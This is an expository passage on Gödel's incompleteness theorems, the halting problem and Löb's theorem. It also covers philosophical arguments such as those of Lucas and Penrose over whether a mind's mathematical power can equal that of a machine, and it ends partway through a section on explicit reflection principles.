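# Modelling a reasoner by its theorems, by its proofs or by its search for proofs, and what each model says it can settle about itself

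## Theorems, proofs and proof search, and the limits Gödel and Turing found

Mathematical logic studies proofs as mathematical objects. In the 1930s it produced two sets of results on the limits of mechanical reasoning. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of axioms containing a modest amount of arithmetic can neither prove nor refute some arithmetical sentences, and cannot prove its own consistency. In 1936 Alan Turing gave a precise definition of a computing machine and showed that no machine can answer certain simple questions about what other machines will do.

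Philosophers and logicians have since applied these results to minds. A working mathematician, an idealised mathematician with unlimited time and a theorem-proving program all prove statements, and each may try to prove statements about itself. One has to choose a model of such a reasoner before asking what it can settle about itself. The model may record only which statements the reasoner proves, it may also record the proofs, or it may follow the search that finds them. Gödel's and Turing's limits take a different form in each of these models.

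Throughout, *reasoner* means the human or machine being modelled, considered as a prover of statements, and T is the formal system that represents it.

### Formal systems and the machines that list their theorems

A formal system consists of a language, which fixes what counts as a sentence, along with axioms and rules of inference for deriving sentences from other sentences. There may be infinitely many axioms, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a mechanical procedure must be able to recognise an axiom and check whether a step follows a rule. A proof of A is a finite list of sentences that ends in A, where every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. A theorem is a sentence that has a proof. A machine can check a whole proof by checking each line, but finding a proof is a different task.

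T is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, in ordinary logic, it proves every sentence. T is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound system is consistent, but the logician Solomon Feferman points out in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* that some consistent systems prove false sentences about whole numbers.

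Turing devised the machines by breaking down what a human clerk does when following fixed rules into the smallest possible steps. A Turing machine works on a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares. At any moment it scans one square and follows one instruction from a finite list. Depending on what the square holds, the machine writes or erases a symbol, moves left or right, and passes to another instruction. In the modern version, the run ends if the machine reaches an instruction marked as final. In Feferman's example, a machine that computes squares starts on a row of n strokes and stops with a row of n² strokes. Most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out anything one would informally call a mechanical procedure, so "program" and "Turing machine" are interchangeable below.

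A set is *decidable* if some program correctly answers yes or no for every candidate member. It is *computably enumerable* ("recursively enumerable" in older books) if some program can list its members, even if no program can list the non-members. If one program can list the members and another can list the non-members, the set is decidable, because a third program can run both side by side and wait for the candidate to appear on one of the lists.

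The theorem set of any formal system, the set of all sentences it can prove, is computably enumerable. A program can list the theorems by numbering every finite sequence of sentences, checking in order whether each sequence is a proof, and printing the last line of each proof. Every theorem eventually appears, but if a sentence has not appeared yet, an observer cannot tell from the list so far whether its proof comes later or it has none.

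Conversely, the sentences that any program lists, together with everything that follows from them by logic, form the theorem set of some formal system. In a 1965 postscript that Feferman quotes, Gödel defined a formal system as "any mechanical procedure for producing formulas". If only the theorem set matters, a reasoner can be represented equally well by axioms and rules or by a machine.

### Two programs for one set of theorems

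A small example shows what the theorem set leaves out. Its language has only the sentences "0 is even", "1 is even", "2 is even" and so on. It has one axiom, "0 is even", and two rules: from "n is even" infer "n+2 is even", and from "n+2 is even" infer "n is even". The theorems are the sentences about 0, 2, 4 and so on.

Here are two programs that list them. Both take the even numbers in order of size, write one line of proof per step, and print the last line when the proof is complete. The first program, Direct, counts up from 0 by twos and stops at the target, so its proofs are as short as possible and the shortest come first. Its proof of "4 is even" has three lines. The second program, Detour, counts up by twos until it is a hundred past the target, then counts back down to it. Its proof of "4 is even" goes up to 104 and back to 4, which takes 103 lines. The proof is needlessly long,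 since the target sentence already appears in its third line, but every step is valid and it ends with the target sentence.

| | Direct | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems ever printed | n is even, for n = 0, 2, 4, … | the same |
| Length of the proof of "4 is even" | 3 lines | 103 lines |
| Step at which "4 is even" appears | 6 | 306 |
| Theorems printed in the first 100 steps | 13 | none |

If we model a reasoner by its set of theorems, Direct and Detour are the same reasoner, because the set doesn't record how or when the reasoner proved each theorem.

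If a reasoner is modelled by its explicit proofs, Direct and Detour are different reasoners, because they produce different proofs of the same sentence. An explicit proof is a particular finite derivation that one can name and check. If the number n codes Direct's three-line proof, one writes n:(4 is even), read "n is a proof that 4 is even". Detour's proof has a different code number, m, and m:(4 is even) also holds.

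The remaining model includes the proof search, the step-by-step process that looks for proofs, with its order, its time limit and (in real reasoners) its errors. This adds information that the explicit proofs leave out. If Direct is changed to idle for a thousand steps before it writes each line, it gives exactly the same proofs in the same order, only later. A model that keeps only the proofs is therefore the same for both versions.

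Feferman makes a similar distinction when he accuses some of the literature on minds and machines of equivocating between how the mathematical mind works and everything it can prove. He compares this with linguistics, where linguists study how speakers generate correct sentences and are less interested in the set of all correct sentences.

Even in computation, what can be done with a set can depend on how its members are described. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, discuss an example from Turing's own work. Turing counted a real number as computable if a program can list its digits. The definition now in use requires a program that produces fractions approaching the number at a known rate. Both definitions pick out the same numbers, but only the modern one provides a mechanical way to turn programs for any two numbers into a program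 for their sum. With digit-listing programs, an adder given 0.222… + 0.777… cannot safely write even the first digit of the answer, because a carry from later digits would turn 0.999… into 1.000…, and it cannot rule out such a carry however many digits it reads.

The results that follow don't apply to the toy system because it is too weak. Its theorem set is decidable by checking the last digit, and its language has no sentences about proofs or programs.

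### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, given any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input. No program solves it. Hamkins and Nenu give the argument in its now standard form. Suppose some program H did solve it. Then we could build a program q that takes any program p as input and runs H to determine whether p halts on input p. If H outputs yes, q loops forever; if H outputs no, q stops. When q is given itself as input, it halts if and only if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so H does not exist. The argument requires only that programs can take programs as input and run one another as subroutines. It uses no axioms of arithmetic and does not assume consistency.

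Hamkins and Nenu did not find the undecidability of the halting problem in Turing's *On Computable Numbers* (1936), though textbooks usually credit it to that paper. Turing designed his machines to run for ever, printing the digits of a real number, and the word "halt" does not occur. He called a machine circular if it writes only finitely many binary digits, and circle-free otherwise. He proved that no machine can sort the circle-free machines from the circular ones, and then that no machine can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Deciding circle-freeness is strictly harder than deciding halting. The printing problem is equivalent to halting, because a solution to either would yield a solution to the other. Stephen Kleene published the halting version with the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named it in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it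 fair to credit Turing, with qualifications, since he created the whole framework.

The printing form is more natural for a reasoner, because a program that lists theorems need never stop, and the question is whether it will ever list a certain sentence. A form of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem can be derived from the undecidability of halting.

### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel assigned a number to every symbol, formula and finite sequence of formulas, so that a machine can convert expressions to numbers and back. Claims about proofs then become claims about numbers. There is an arithmetical formula, the *proof predicate*, that holds of two numbers exactly when the first codes a proof in T of the sentence coded by the second. So n:A becomes a sentence of arithmetic. If T contains a little arithmetic, then for any particular n and A it proves n:A when n:A is true and refutes it when it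 is false, because checking a given proof is a finite computation.

Adding "there exists an n" in front gives the *provability operator*. □A is the statement, written inside T, that A has a proof in T. If A has a proof, T proves □A, but if A has none, T may well be unable to prove that it has none.

The diagonalization lemma provides what people loosely call self-reference. For any formula C(x) about numbers, one can construct a sentence D such that T proves "D if and only if C holds of D's code number". The Stanford Encyclopedia cautions that the two sides are provably equivalent in T but don't have the same meaning, so the popular reading of D as "I have property C" is a figure of speech.

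Apply the lemma to "has no proof in T" and the result is the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G.

**First incompleteness theorem.** Let T be a formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, Q. If T is consistent, T does not prove G. If T is 1-consistent, T does not prove ¬G either.

Q has seven axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and no principle of induction. To be 1-consistent is to prove no false sentence of the form "there is a number with such-and-such a mechanically checkable property". The two halves of the theorem use different assumptions, and the proof shows why:

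- Suppose T proves G. Then a proof exists, so T also proves □G. But from G and the equivalence T proves ¬□G, and so T is inconsistent.
- Suppose T proves ¬G. Then by the equivalence it proves □G, which is to say that a proof of G exists. If T is consistent there is no such proof, since T already proves ¬G. T has then proved a false existence claim, and it is not 1-consistent.

J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. He replaced "there is a proof of A" with "there is a proof of A, and no proof of not-A has a smaller code number". If T is consistent, it can neither prove nor refute the sentence that the diagonalization lemma yields from this altered predicate.

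The "enough arithmetic" that Gödel's first theorem requires is very little. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) checks both of Gödel's theorems with the proof assistant Lean, and its version of the first assumes only a system named R₀. Apart from the laws of equality, R₀ contains the correct sums and products of particular numbers, the fact that any two different numbers are unequal, and, for each n, a statement of which numbers lie below n. Some theories fall short of the requirement and are complete, such as the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication.

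If T is consistent, G is true, because G is equivalent to its own unprovability in T and T does not prove it. Its unprovability is relative to T, and the Stanford Encyclopedia corrects the misreading that it is absolute. The system formed by adding G to T as an axiom proves G in one line, but it has a Gödel sentence of its own.

For the second theorem, write Con(T) for ¬□(0=1), the single sentence that no number codes a proof of 0=1 in T.

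**Second incompleteness theorem.** Let T be a consistent formal system that contains somewhat more arithmetic, including induction for existence claims of the kind just described. Then T does not prove Con(T).

Saitou and Noguchi use this much arithmetic, a system called IΣ₁, as their base. Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard system for whole numbers, allows induction for every formula, so it is more than strong enough.

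A consistent theory T can still *refute* Con(T), but a 1-consistent one cannot. *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng, 2020) states that G is independent of T exactly when T together with Con(T) is consistent. Some consistent systems fail this condition. If PA is consistent, one example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which is consistent because PA does not prove Con(PA). This system proves a falsehood, since ¬Con(PA) is false. It also proves its own inconsistency, because any proof of 0=1 from PA's axioms would also be a proof from the larger set.

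Unlike the first theorem, the second depends on how one writes the consistency statement. When T is consistent, Rosser's altered provability predicate applies to exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one, yet T can prove the "consistency" statement built from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia, following a 1960 paper by Feferman, calls the first theorem extensional, because it only needs a formula that picks out the right set of theorems, and the second intensional, because the formula must also express provability in the right way.

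If T is consistent, it proves that 0 does not code a proof of 0=1, that 1 does not, and so on for every number. It does not prove Con(T), the general sentence that covers all these instances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses this formula to show that a general claim can be unprovable even when each of its instances is provable.

### Three conditions on □ and Löb's theorem

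What does it take for a formula to express provability "in the right way"? The usual answer is a list of three conditions. Writing T ⊢ A for "T proves A", they are:

- **D1.** If T ⊢ A, then T ⊢ □A.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □A → □□A.

By D1, if T proves A, then T also proves that A is provable in T. By D2, T proves that B is provable whenever "if A then B" and A are both provable. By D3, T proves its own version of D1, that whenever A is provable, "A is provable" is also provable.

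The conditions derive from five used in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955), four of which were already in a textbook by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. Henkin had asked in 1952 whether a sentence that is provably equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. Gödel's G, by contrast, is provably equivalent to its own unprovability. M. H. Löb answered that Henkin's sentence is provable, and at a referee's suggestion he restated his result in a more general form.

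**Löb's theorem.** If T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.

If T proves "if A is provable, then A", then T already proves A. To derive this, suppose that T ⊢ □A → A.

1. T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A), for some sentence B. The diagonalization lemma supplies it.
2. T ⊢ □(B → (□B → A)), by D1 applied to the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □B → □(□B → A), by D2 from line 2.
4. T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □A), by D2 again, applied to the right-hand side of line 3.
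5. T ⊢ □B → □□B, by D3.
6. T ⊢ □B → □A, from lines 4 and 5.
7. T ⊢ □B → A, from line 6 and the supposition.
8. T ⊢ B, from line 7 and the right-to-left half of line 1.
9. T ⊢ □B, by D1 from line 8.
10. T ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The supposition enters only once, at line 7. Everything before that holds for any A whatever.

Löb's paper also gives the argument in everyday language, again at the referee's suggestion. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then what it states holds and its "if" clause is satisfied, so A is true. This shows that if B is true, A is true. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true, whatever sentence A is. This argument is a paradox when it is about truth, but replacing truth with provability makes it a theorem, because the step from "A is provable" to A is not automatic and has to be assumed.

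Henkin's sentence drops out at once. If T proves H ↔ □H, then it proves □H → H, and so it proves H.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem, and Arbital's *Löb's theorem* derives it in the same way. Suppose T proves Con(T), that is, ¬□(0=1). Then T also proves □(0=1) → 0=1, because a conditional is provable whenever its "if" part is refutable. By Löb's theorem, with 0=1 as A, T proves 0=1. T also refutes 0=1, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T that meets the three conditions therefore does not prove Con(T).

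Sentences of the form □A → A are called *reflection principles*. If T is sound, they are all true, but by Löb's theorem T proves □A → A only when it also proves A. A reasoner modelled by T therefore cannot prove in advance that a proof of A would be correct unless it can already prove A.

### Five questions a reasoner can ask about itself

The limits bear on five questions that sound like introspection when asked in the first person. Each also has a formal counterpart when T or a program represents the reasoner.

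1. **Am I consistent?** The obvious counterpart is Con(T), though the Rosser case shows that the wording matters.
2. **If I prove A, is A true?** This is the reflection principle □A → A. It also has an explicit form, "if n is a proof of A, then A", which concerns one particular derivation where □A speaks only of there being some derivation or other.
3. **Will I ever prove A?** A yes is □A and a no is ¬□A. Asked of a machine that lists theorems, this is Turing's printing problem.
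4. **Will I prove A within n steps?** For "4 is even" and a hundred steps, the answer is yes for Direct and no for Detour. A bystander can always find out by running the program for n steps, although a reasoner that wants the answer sooner needs some other method.
5. **Which program am I?** A full answer would be a text of the program together with grounds for believing it to be the right text. Someone who saw only the finished list of theorems could not say whether Direct or Detour had produced it.

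## The view that a mind's mathematical power is the set of theorems it can prove

For some questions it makes no difference whether Direct or Detour produced the list. One mathematician may see how to prove a theorem from a diagram, while another needs a month and several false starts to prove it. Anyone who wants to know how much mathematics people can prove can ignore these differences and ask only which theorems the two could eventually prove. Limits on which sentences a machine can list are also hard to escape. If no machine can list a certain set of sentences, a faster machine or a cleverer order of search won't help.

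The theorem set matters most in the dispute over *mechanism*, the thesis that the mind, or at least its mathematical part, is equivalent to some Turing machine. Stanisław Krajewski, in an essay in Studia Semiotyczne's *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), ranks the versions of mechanism by strength. The physician La Mettrie made a very strong claim in 1747, that a human being is a machine in both body and mind. A much weaker claim is that some machine could reproduce the results of the mind's work in arithmetic, however the mind reaches them. The stronger versions all imply this one, so refuting it would refute them all, which gives opponents of mechanism good reason to argue about theorem sets. Mechanists also have a reason to do so, because they can then state their thesis without a theory of how people think.

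Since Gödel's 1965 postscript treats machines and formal systems as interchangeable, the question whether a machine could match the mind becomes a question about whether two sets of sentences are the same. Feferman puts mechanism in this form:

The First Formalist-Mechanist Thesis is that the mind is mechanical in its mathematical thought, in the sense that all actual and potential mathematical theorems are exactly the theorems of some formal system.

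The thesis covers only mathematical thought, so someone could accept it and still deny that the rest of mental life is mechanical. It is also a claim that a suitable system exists, and it doesn't specify which one.

Raatikainen points out in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments* that a machine that prints numbers corresponds to a formal system only under a coding that fixes which number stands for which sentence. Under another coding, the same machine may list the theorems of a different theory, or of no theory at all, so "the machine's Gödel sentence" has no meaning until the coding is fixed. Computability theory alone can't distinguish Robinson arithmetic from the strongest set theories, because a computable renumbering turns the theorem numbers of one into those of the other. The model must therefore use a set of sentences with fixed meanings, not just a set of numbers.

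### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel discussed minds and machines in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951, which remained unpublished until 1995. He distinguished objective mathematics, meaning all true mathematical statements, from subjective mathematics, meaning everything humans can prove. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, reconstructs the lecture as a series of claims about three sets. Restricted to arithmetic, they are:

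- Tr, the set of true sentences;
- K, the set of sentences that a human mind could in principle prove with mathematical certainty;
- Th(T), the theorem set of a formal system T that contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply.

If T is sound, Th(T) leaves out part of Tr, namely Con(T). This claim has nothing to do with minds.

Gödel next claims that if a human can prove that T is sound, then K is not Th(T). Whoever proves that T is sound can also prove Con(T), which is not in Th(T). So a person contradicts himself if he sets up a system, claims to perceive with mathematical certainty that its axioms and rules are correct, and also claims that they contain all of mathematics.

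Second-order arithmetic, which also has axioms about sets of numbers, proves the consistency of PA. Third-order arithmetic proves the consistency of second-order arithmetic, and the pattern continues upwards. If humans can prove each of these systems sound, then K, the set of theorems humans can prove, goes beyond each of them. Gödel didn't conclude that K goes beyond every formal system, because there might still be a system that proves exactly the theorems in K and that no human can prove sound. In that case, he remarked, the mind would mistake its inability to understand itself for boundlessness.

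He concluded instead that either no formal system has K as its theorem set, or there are *absolutely undecidable* sentences of arithmetic, which humans can neither prove nor refute by any means.

1. K is a definite set of sentences.
2. Every sentence in K is true.
3. K contains enough arithmetic for the second incompleteness theorem.
4. Suppose that some formal system T has exactly K as its theorem set.
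5. By 2, T is sound and therefore consistent, so Con(T) is true.
6. By 3 and the second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T), so Con(T) is not in K.
7. ¬Con(T) is false, so by 2 it is not in K either.
8. Therefore Con(T) is absolutely undecidable.

Both halves of the disjunction may be true. The undecidable sentence would be of a simple kind, equivalent to the claim that a certain equation has no whole-number solutions.

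Gödel assumed that humans prove only truths, but Feferman observes that the argument needs only their consistency. With that weaker premise, line 7 needs a repair, because a consistent mind might wrongly prove ¬Con(T), just as PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency. Using Rosser's sentence instead fixes this, since a consistent T neither proves nor refutes it.

Gödel believed that no machine matches the mind and that no mathematical question is beyond the mind. He could prove neither belief, so he settled for their disjunction, which he called a "mathematically established fact". Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, rejects that description because of line 1. A related theorem, that no set of sentences is both Tr and the theorem set of a formal system, is purely mathematical. It follows immediately from Alfred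 Tarski's theorem that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Turning it into a result about people requires putting K in place of "set of sentences", which is legitimate only if "everything humans can demonstrate" picks out a set, and no theorem shows that it does. The same substitution would give an equally "established" disjunction about everything mechanically demonstrable.

Avron doubts that K is definite because mathematicians disagree about what counts as a proof. Constructivists reject arguments that classical mathematicians use every day. Some set theorists claim to see that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and others, including Avron, do not. These disagreements affect arithmetic, although Penrose, whose own argument comes below, regards them as too remote to do so. Let ZFC be the standard axioms of set theory, within which mathematicians can develop almost all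 of mathematics, and let I be a further axiom asserting that some very large set exists. The consistency of ZFC with I can be stated as a sentence of arithmetic. A mathematician who knows that I is true also knows that this sentence is true, but one who doubts I seems to have no way of knowing it.

This is a good objection to "mathematically established", but it doesn't help a mechanist, because the first Formalist-Mechanist Thesis also refers to all theorems, actual or potential, as one set. Anyone who asserts that thesis grants line 1 and, given lines 2 and 3, has to accept that there are absolutely undecidable sentences.

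Gödel also thought that if no formal system has K as its theorem set, the mind's working cannot be reduced to that of the brain, which appears to be a finite machine. Avron distinguishes two theses that go by the name of Church's thesis. The usual one concerns what a person or device can compute by following a fixed procedure. Gödel's conclusion also requires the claim that a physical machine, however it works, can produce only what some Turing machine could produce. This second thesis is about the physical world, and the evidence for the usual thesis doesn't establish it.

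### Lucas's argument

In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem proves mechanism false. The logician Emil Post had the idea earlier, writing in 1941 that once someone has built a machine for logic, "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Post then gave up the conclusion that humans are not machines and decided it follows only that a human cannot construct a machine that does all the thinking a human can.

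Krajewski reconstructs Lucas's argument in four steps:

1. Suppose that a machine M is equivalent to the mind. M has finitely many states and instructions, so it corresponds to a formal system T.
2. M must be able to state truths of arithmetic. The sentences that it produces "as being true" are the theorems of T.
3. T is consistent, since an inconsistent system would be no model of a mind. By Gödel's theorem T does not prove its Gödel sentence G, so M cannot produce G as true.
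4. We can follow Gödel's proof and see that G is true. The mind can therefore do something that M cannot. Since M could have been any machine, no machine is equivalent to the mind.

The usual objection is to step 4. Hilary Putnam raised it in 1960, before Lucas's paper, against a similar argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's proof establishes that if T is consistent, then G is true. Any machine whose theorems include those of PA can prove this conditional too, so it gives the human no advantage. To conclude that G is true, the human must also know that T is consistent, and Gödel's proof doesn't show this.

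For a familiar, weak system, the missing knowledge is easy to come by. Raatikainen suspects that textbooks mislead people by starting with such systems. Koellner gives a case in which nobody has it. He adds the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, to PA as an axiom. Georg Kreisel showed that the conjecture can be stated as a universal sentence of arithmetic, one that ascribes a mechanically checkable property to every number. If the conjecture is false, some number is a counterexample, which PA can verify by calculation, so the enlarged system is inconsistent. If it is true, the enlarged system has only true axioms and is consistent. Anyone who could see whether the system is consistent could therefore see whether the Riemann Hypothesis is true.

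The same reasoning applies to every universal sentence of arithmetic. Lucas claimed that the mind can surpass any consistent machine, which would require it to recognise the consistency of any consistent system. Raatikainen points out that such a mind could settle every open problem that can be stated as a universal sentence, and he sees no reason to think that humans have this power.

Lucas had anticipated part of the objection. He wrote that a mind may reasonably assert its own consistency, because thought would be impossible without assuming it. He compared people's contradictions to the occasional malfunctions of a machine. He also thought that we can, in a sense, *decide* to be consistent, by resolving not to tolerate contradictions and to withdraw one side of any that appear.

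Such a resolution governs what people do after they find a contradiction, but it is not evidence that no undiscovered contradiction exists. The logician Gottlob Frege surely meant his system of logic to be consistent, but it was not. Avron, citing Martin Davis, adds systems by Haskell Curry, Alonzo Church, W. V. Quine and Rosser, which all turned out to be inconsistent although their principles had seemed correct. Krajewski partly agrees with Lucas. He finds it very implausible that our minds are hopelessly inconsistent, and he treats consistency as an ideal that guides mathematics even though nobody can be certain of having reached it.

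The more serious problem is that Lucas's answer concerns the reasoner's own consistency, while step 4 needs the consistency of T, which is given as a list of axioms or the text of a program. Raatikainen is willing to grant that whatever humans prove with mathematical certainty is true, and therefore consistent, because of what "prove" means here. But to get from "I am consistent" to Con(T), the reasoner must also know that T proves exactly what they can prove, and a mechanist need not claim that anyone knows this.

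In later papers Lucas presented the argument as a debate. The mechanist claims that a particular machine is equivalent to the mind, and so vouches for its consistency. If the mechanist hesitates to vouch for it, Lucas asks whether the machine would prove its own Gödel sentence. If it would, the machine is inconsistent and is ruled out. If it would not, the machine is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true, so the mind can recognize a truth that the machine cannot prove.

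The mechanist may not know whether the machine is consistent, however. Krajewski repeats an argument, which Hao Wang used in 1974, that no program can list all the consistent machines and no others. If one could, another program could list the Gödel sentences of exactly those machines. These sentences are all true, so the second program would itself be a consistent machine, and its own Gödel sentence would be on its list. But Gödel's theorem rules out a consistent machine that produces its own Gödel sentence. A mechanist who could certify every consistent machine would therefore have an ability that no machine has, and Lucas cannot assume such an ability in a proof that minds surpass machines. A program can also ask whether a machine is consistent and draw the same conclusions from the answer as Lucas does.

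Krajewski also proves a theorem that applies to any systematic version of the method, whether or not it uses Gödel sentences. Number all the machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Let F be a method that takes a machine's number and replies with a sentence of arithmetic that the machine supposedly can't produce. Assume that:

- some program computes F, though it may give no reply for some machines;
- F gives a reply for every consistent machine;
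- if Mₙ is consistent, F(n) is not among the sentences that Mₙ produces.

**Inconsistency Theorem.** The set of all F's replies is inconsistent.

To prove it, let A be the set of F's replies. Since a program computes F, some machine Mₖ lists A. Suppose that A is consistent. Then Mₖ is a consistent machine, so F gives a reply F(k) that Mₖ does not list. But F(k) is in A, so Mₖ does list it, which is a contradiction.

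No program replies to exactly the consistent machines, so F must also reply to some inconsistent ones. When the replies are Gödel sentences, the replies to inconsistent machines are false.

Lucas could deny that any program computes his replies, but he would then be assuming the non-mechanical power he set out to prove. He could instead reply only to machines he knows to be consistent. The theorem doesn't apply to this more careful policy, but the policy doesn't refute mechanism either, because the machine equivalent to Lucas might be one whose consistency he can't establish.

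### Penrose and "knowably sound" algorithms

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), basing it on Turing's halting theorem. Let A be a program that embodies all the methods by which mathematicians establish that a program never halts. Given the text of a program p, A halts if it establishes that p never halts when run on its own text, and otherwise A runs for ever. Suppose that A is sound, meaning that it establishes no falsehoods, and that it is run on its own text. If A halted, it would have established that it never halts on that text, which would be false. So A never halts on its own text, and it never establishes this fact. But anyone who knows that A is sound can establish it by this reasoning, so A does not embody all the mathematicians' methods.

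Penrose's stated conclusion is only that mathematicians do not use a "knowably sound" algorithm to ascertain mathematical truth. Koellner identifies this as Gödel's conditional claim that if humans can prove T sound, then K is not Th(T). The conclusion is correct, and a mechanist can accept it, because it allows for a sound algorithm that no one can know to be sound.

Penrose distinguishes three cases in order to rule out every algorithm. Mathematicians might know the algorithm and know that it is equivalent to their own reasoning, know the algorithm but not the equivalence, or not know the algorithm at all. He refutes the first case with Gödel's theorem and dismisses the other two as implausible. Putnam complained that Penrose had overlooked the possibility that people might have the full text of the program and still not understand it well enough to say whether what it proves is consistent.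 Large commercial programs are already hard to understand in this way. Krajewski imagines robots evolving on the Moon until one of them, Luke, has exactly Lucas's mathematical abilities. Human engineers could copy out Luke's program without being able to tell that it proves what Lucas can prove, or that it is consistent.

Penrose answers that an incomprehensible algorithm "flies in the face of what mathematics is all about", since mathematicians build their subject from simple and obvious ingredients. Krajewski suggests treating this as an extra premise. The premise is that any theory that covers our knowledge of the whole numbers must rest on transparent axioms and rules, so that anyone who sees the theory can understand it and recognise that it is consistent. Together with Gödel's results, this implies that no formal system matches the mind. The premise describes quite well the axioms that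 mathematicians write down and teach. But it is a view about the nature of mathematics, not a theorem, and it excludes a hidden program like Luke's, which might produce the mathematicians' sense that an axiom is obvious. Penrose later offered another argument, meant to do without "knowably".

Krajewski's Inconsistency Theorem has a counterpart for Penrose, who would reply only to sound machines. If a program computes a reply to every sound machine, at least one of its replies is false. The proof is the same, with "sound" in place of "consistent".

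### Evidence that is not mathematical

Gödel saw another way for mechanism to survive. In a footnote to the 1951 lecture, he allowed that brain physiology might advance until people knew "with empirical certainty" both that the brain is a Turing machine and how the part that does mathematics works. Kreisel made a similar point in 1972 when he said that we could never have mathematical evidence that a particular formal system captures all correct mathematical reasoning, but that we might have evidence of another kind. Feferman calls this the mechanist's empirical defence and thinks none of the arguments against mechanism withstands it.

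Suppose experiments convince scientists that K is the theorem set of a particular system T. They also believe that mathematicians prove only truths, so they infer that T is consistent. The inference is reasonable, but its conclusion is no more certain than the experiments. K contains only what humans can prove with mathematical certainty, so the scientists' belief in Con(T) does not put Con(T) into K. They have not proved anything that T cannot prove, so the contradiction Lucas needs does not arise.

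Raatikainen separates several mechanist theses that he thinks Lucas and Penrose run together. They fare differently:

| Mechanist thesis | Do Gödel's theorems refute it? |
|---|---|
| K is the theorem set of some formal system | No |
| K is the theorem set of this particular system T | No |
| K is the theorem set of this T, and humans know with mathematical certainty both that this is so and that T is consistent | Yes |

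Lucas wrote in 1961 that a mind can always step outside a system and give informal arguments for its consistency, arguments that nobody could completely formalise. Raatikainen replies that if these arguments fall short of mathematical certainty, they are compatible with mechanism. If they are mathematically certain, Lucas is claiming that humans have absolutely certain proofs that cannot, even in principle, be formalised. Gödel's theorems do not establish that claim, so it would need a separate argument.

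Avron's candidate for T is ZFC. He believes, on empirical grounds, that ZFC proves every universal sentence of arithmetic that anyone will ever prove with absolute certainty. He also finds it plausible that for each universal sentence of arithmetic that ZFC proves, there is some absolutely certain system that proves it. He thinks we will most probably never know with absolute certainty that ZFC is consistent.

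The philosopher Stewart Shapiro ruled out ZFC, arguing that we know its Gödel sentence is true. Avron agrees that we know this in the way we know that the sun will rise tomorrow, because the best mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century and nobody has found a contradiction. But they have not demonstrated the sentence's truth with mathematical certainty, and K was supposed to contain only what humans can prove to that standard.

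A person can be certain of each theorem without being certain of the system. Gödel noted that someone contradicts himself if he claims to perceive that all his axioms are correct and that they contain all of mathematics, but not if he says only that he expects to perceive the axioms to be true one after another.

Avron, himself a predicativist, thinks most specialists already accept a real example. Predicativists refuse to define a set by reference to a totality that already includes it. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently described formal systems that, they claimed, prove exactly the arithmetical sentences that a predicativist can prove with certainty. According to Feferman, a predicativist can prove each theorem of these systems but cannot establish that the systems as a whole are correct. Feferman did not accept the predicativists' restrictions, and thought that he could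 establish their correctness himself. If he was right, an outsider can know which formal system matches a predicativist's arithmetic, but the predicativist cannot know this without giving up his principles.

His two examples conflict, though. Avron holds that predicative mathematics is exactly the part of mathematics that deserves to be called absolutely certain. But ZFC proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, a universal sentence of arithmetic that the predicative systems are too weak to prove. If only predicative mathematics is absolutely certain, ZFC proves too much to match K.

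## The view that a reasoner should be modelled by its explicit proofs

Feferman's predicativist can prove each theorem of a certain system but cannot establish that the whole system is correct. A formal system T has a similar limitation when it reasons about itself. By Löb's theorem, T proves "if A is provable, then A" only when it already proves A. But for every number n and every sentence A, T proves "if n is a proof of A, then A". Gödel noticed this in a 1938 lecture that was not published until 1995. By then the logician Sergei Artemov and a colleague had found it independently, as Artemov recounts in *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025).

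A model that includes only the reasoner's theorems has no names for proofs, so it cannot express the difference between these two statements. Artemov has based a logic on this difference, as well as a disputed claim that arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

### Explicit reflection

The second statement, n:A → A, is the explicit form of the reflection principle. To see why T always proves it, take any n and A. A machine can check whether n codes a proof of A in T, so there are two cases:

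- If n is a proof of A, then T proves A. It therefore proves every conditional that has A as its "then" part, including n:A → A.
- If n is not a proof of A, then T can verify this by calculation, so it proves ¬(n:A). It therefore proves n:A → A, because the "if" part is refutable.

The argument does not assume that T is sound, or even consistent.

The other form, □A → A, means the same as "for every x, if x is a proof of A, then A". T proves every instance of this statement, but not always the statement itself. The argument in the first case above does not generalise, because it gets A from the proof that n codes, and with an unspecified x in place of n there is no such proof to use.

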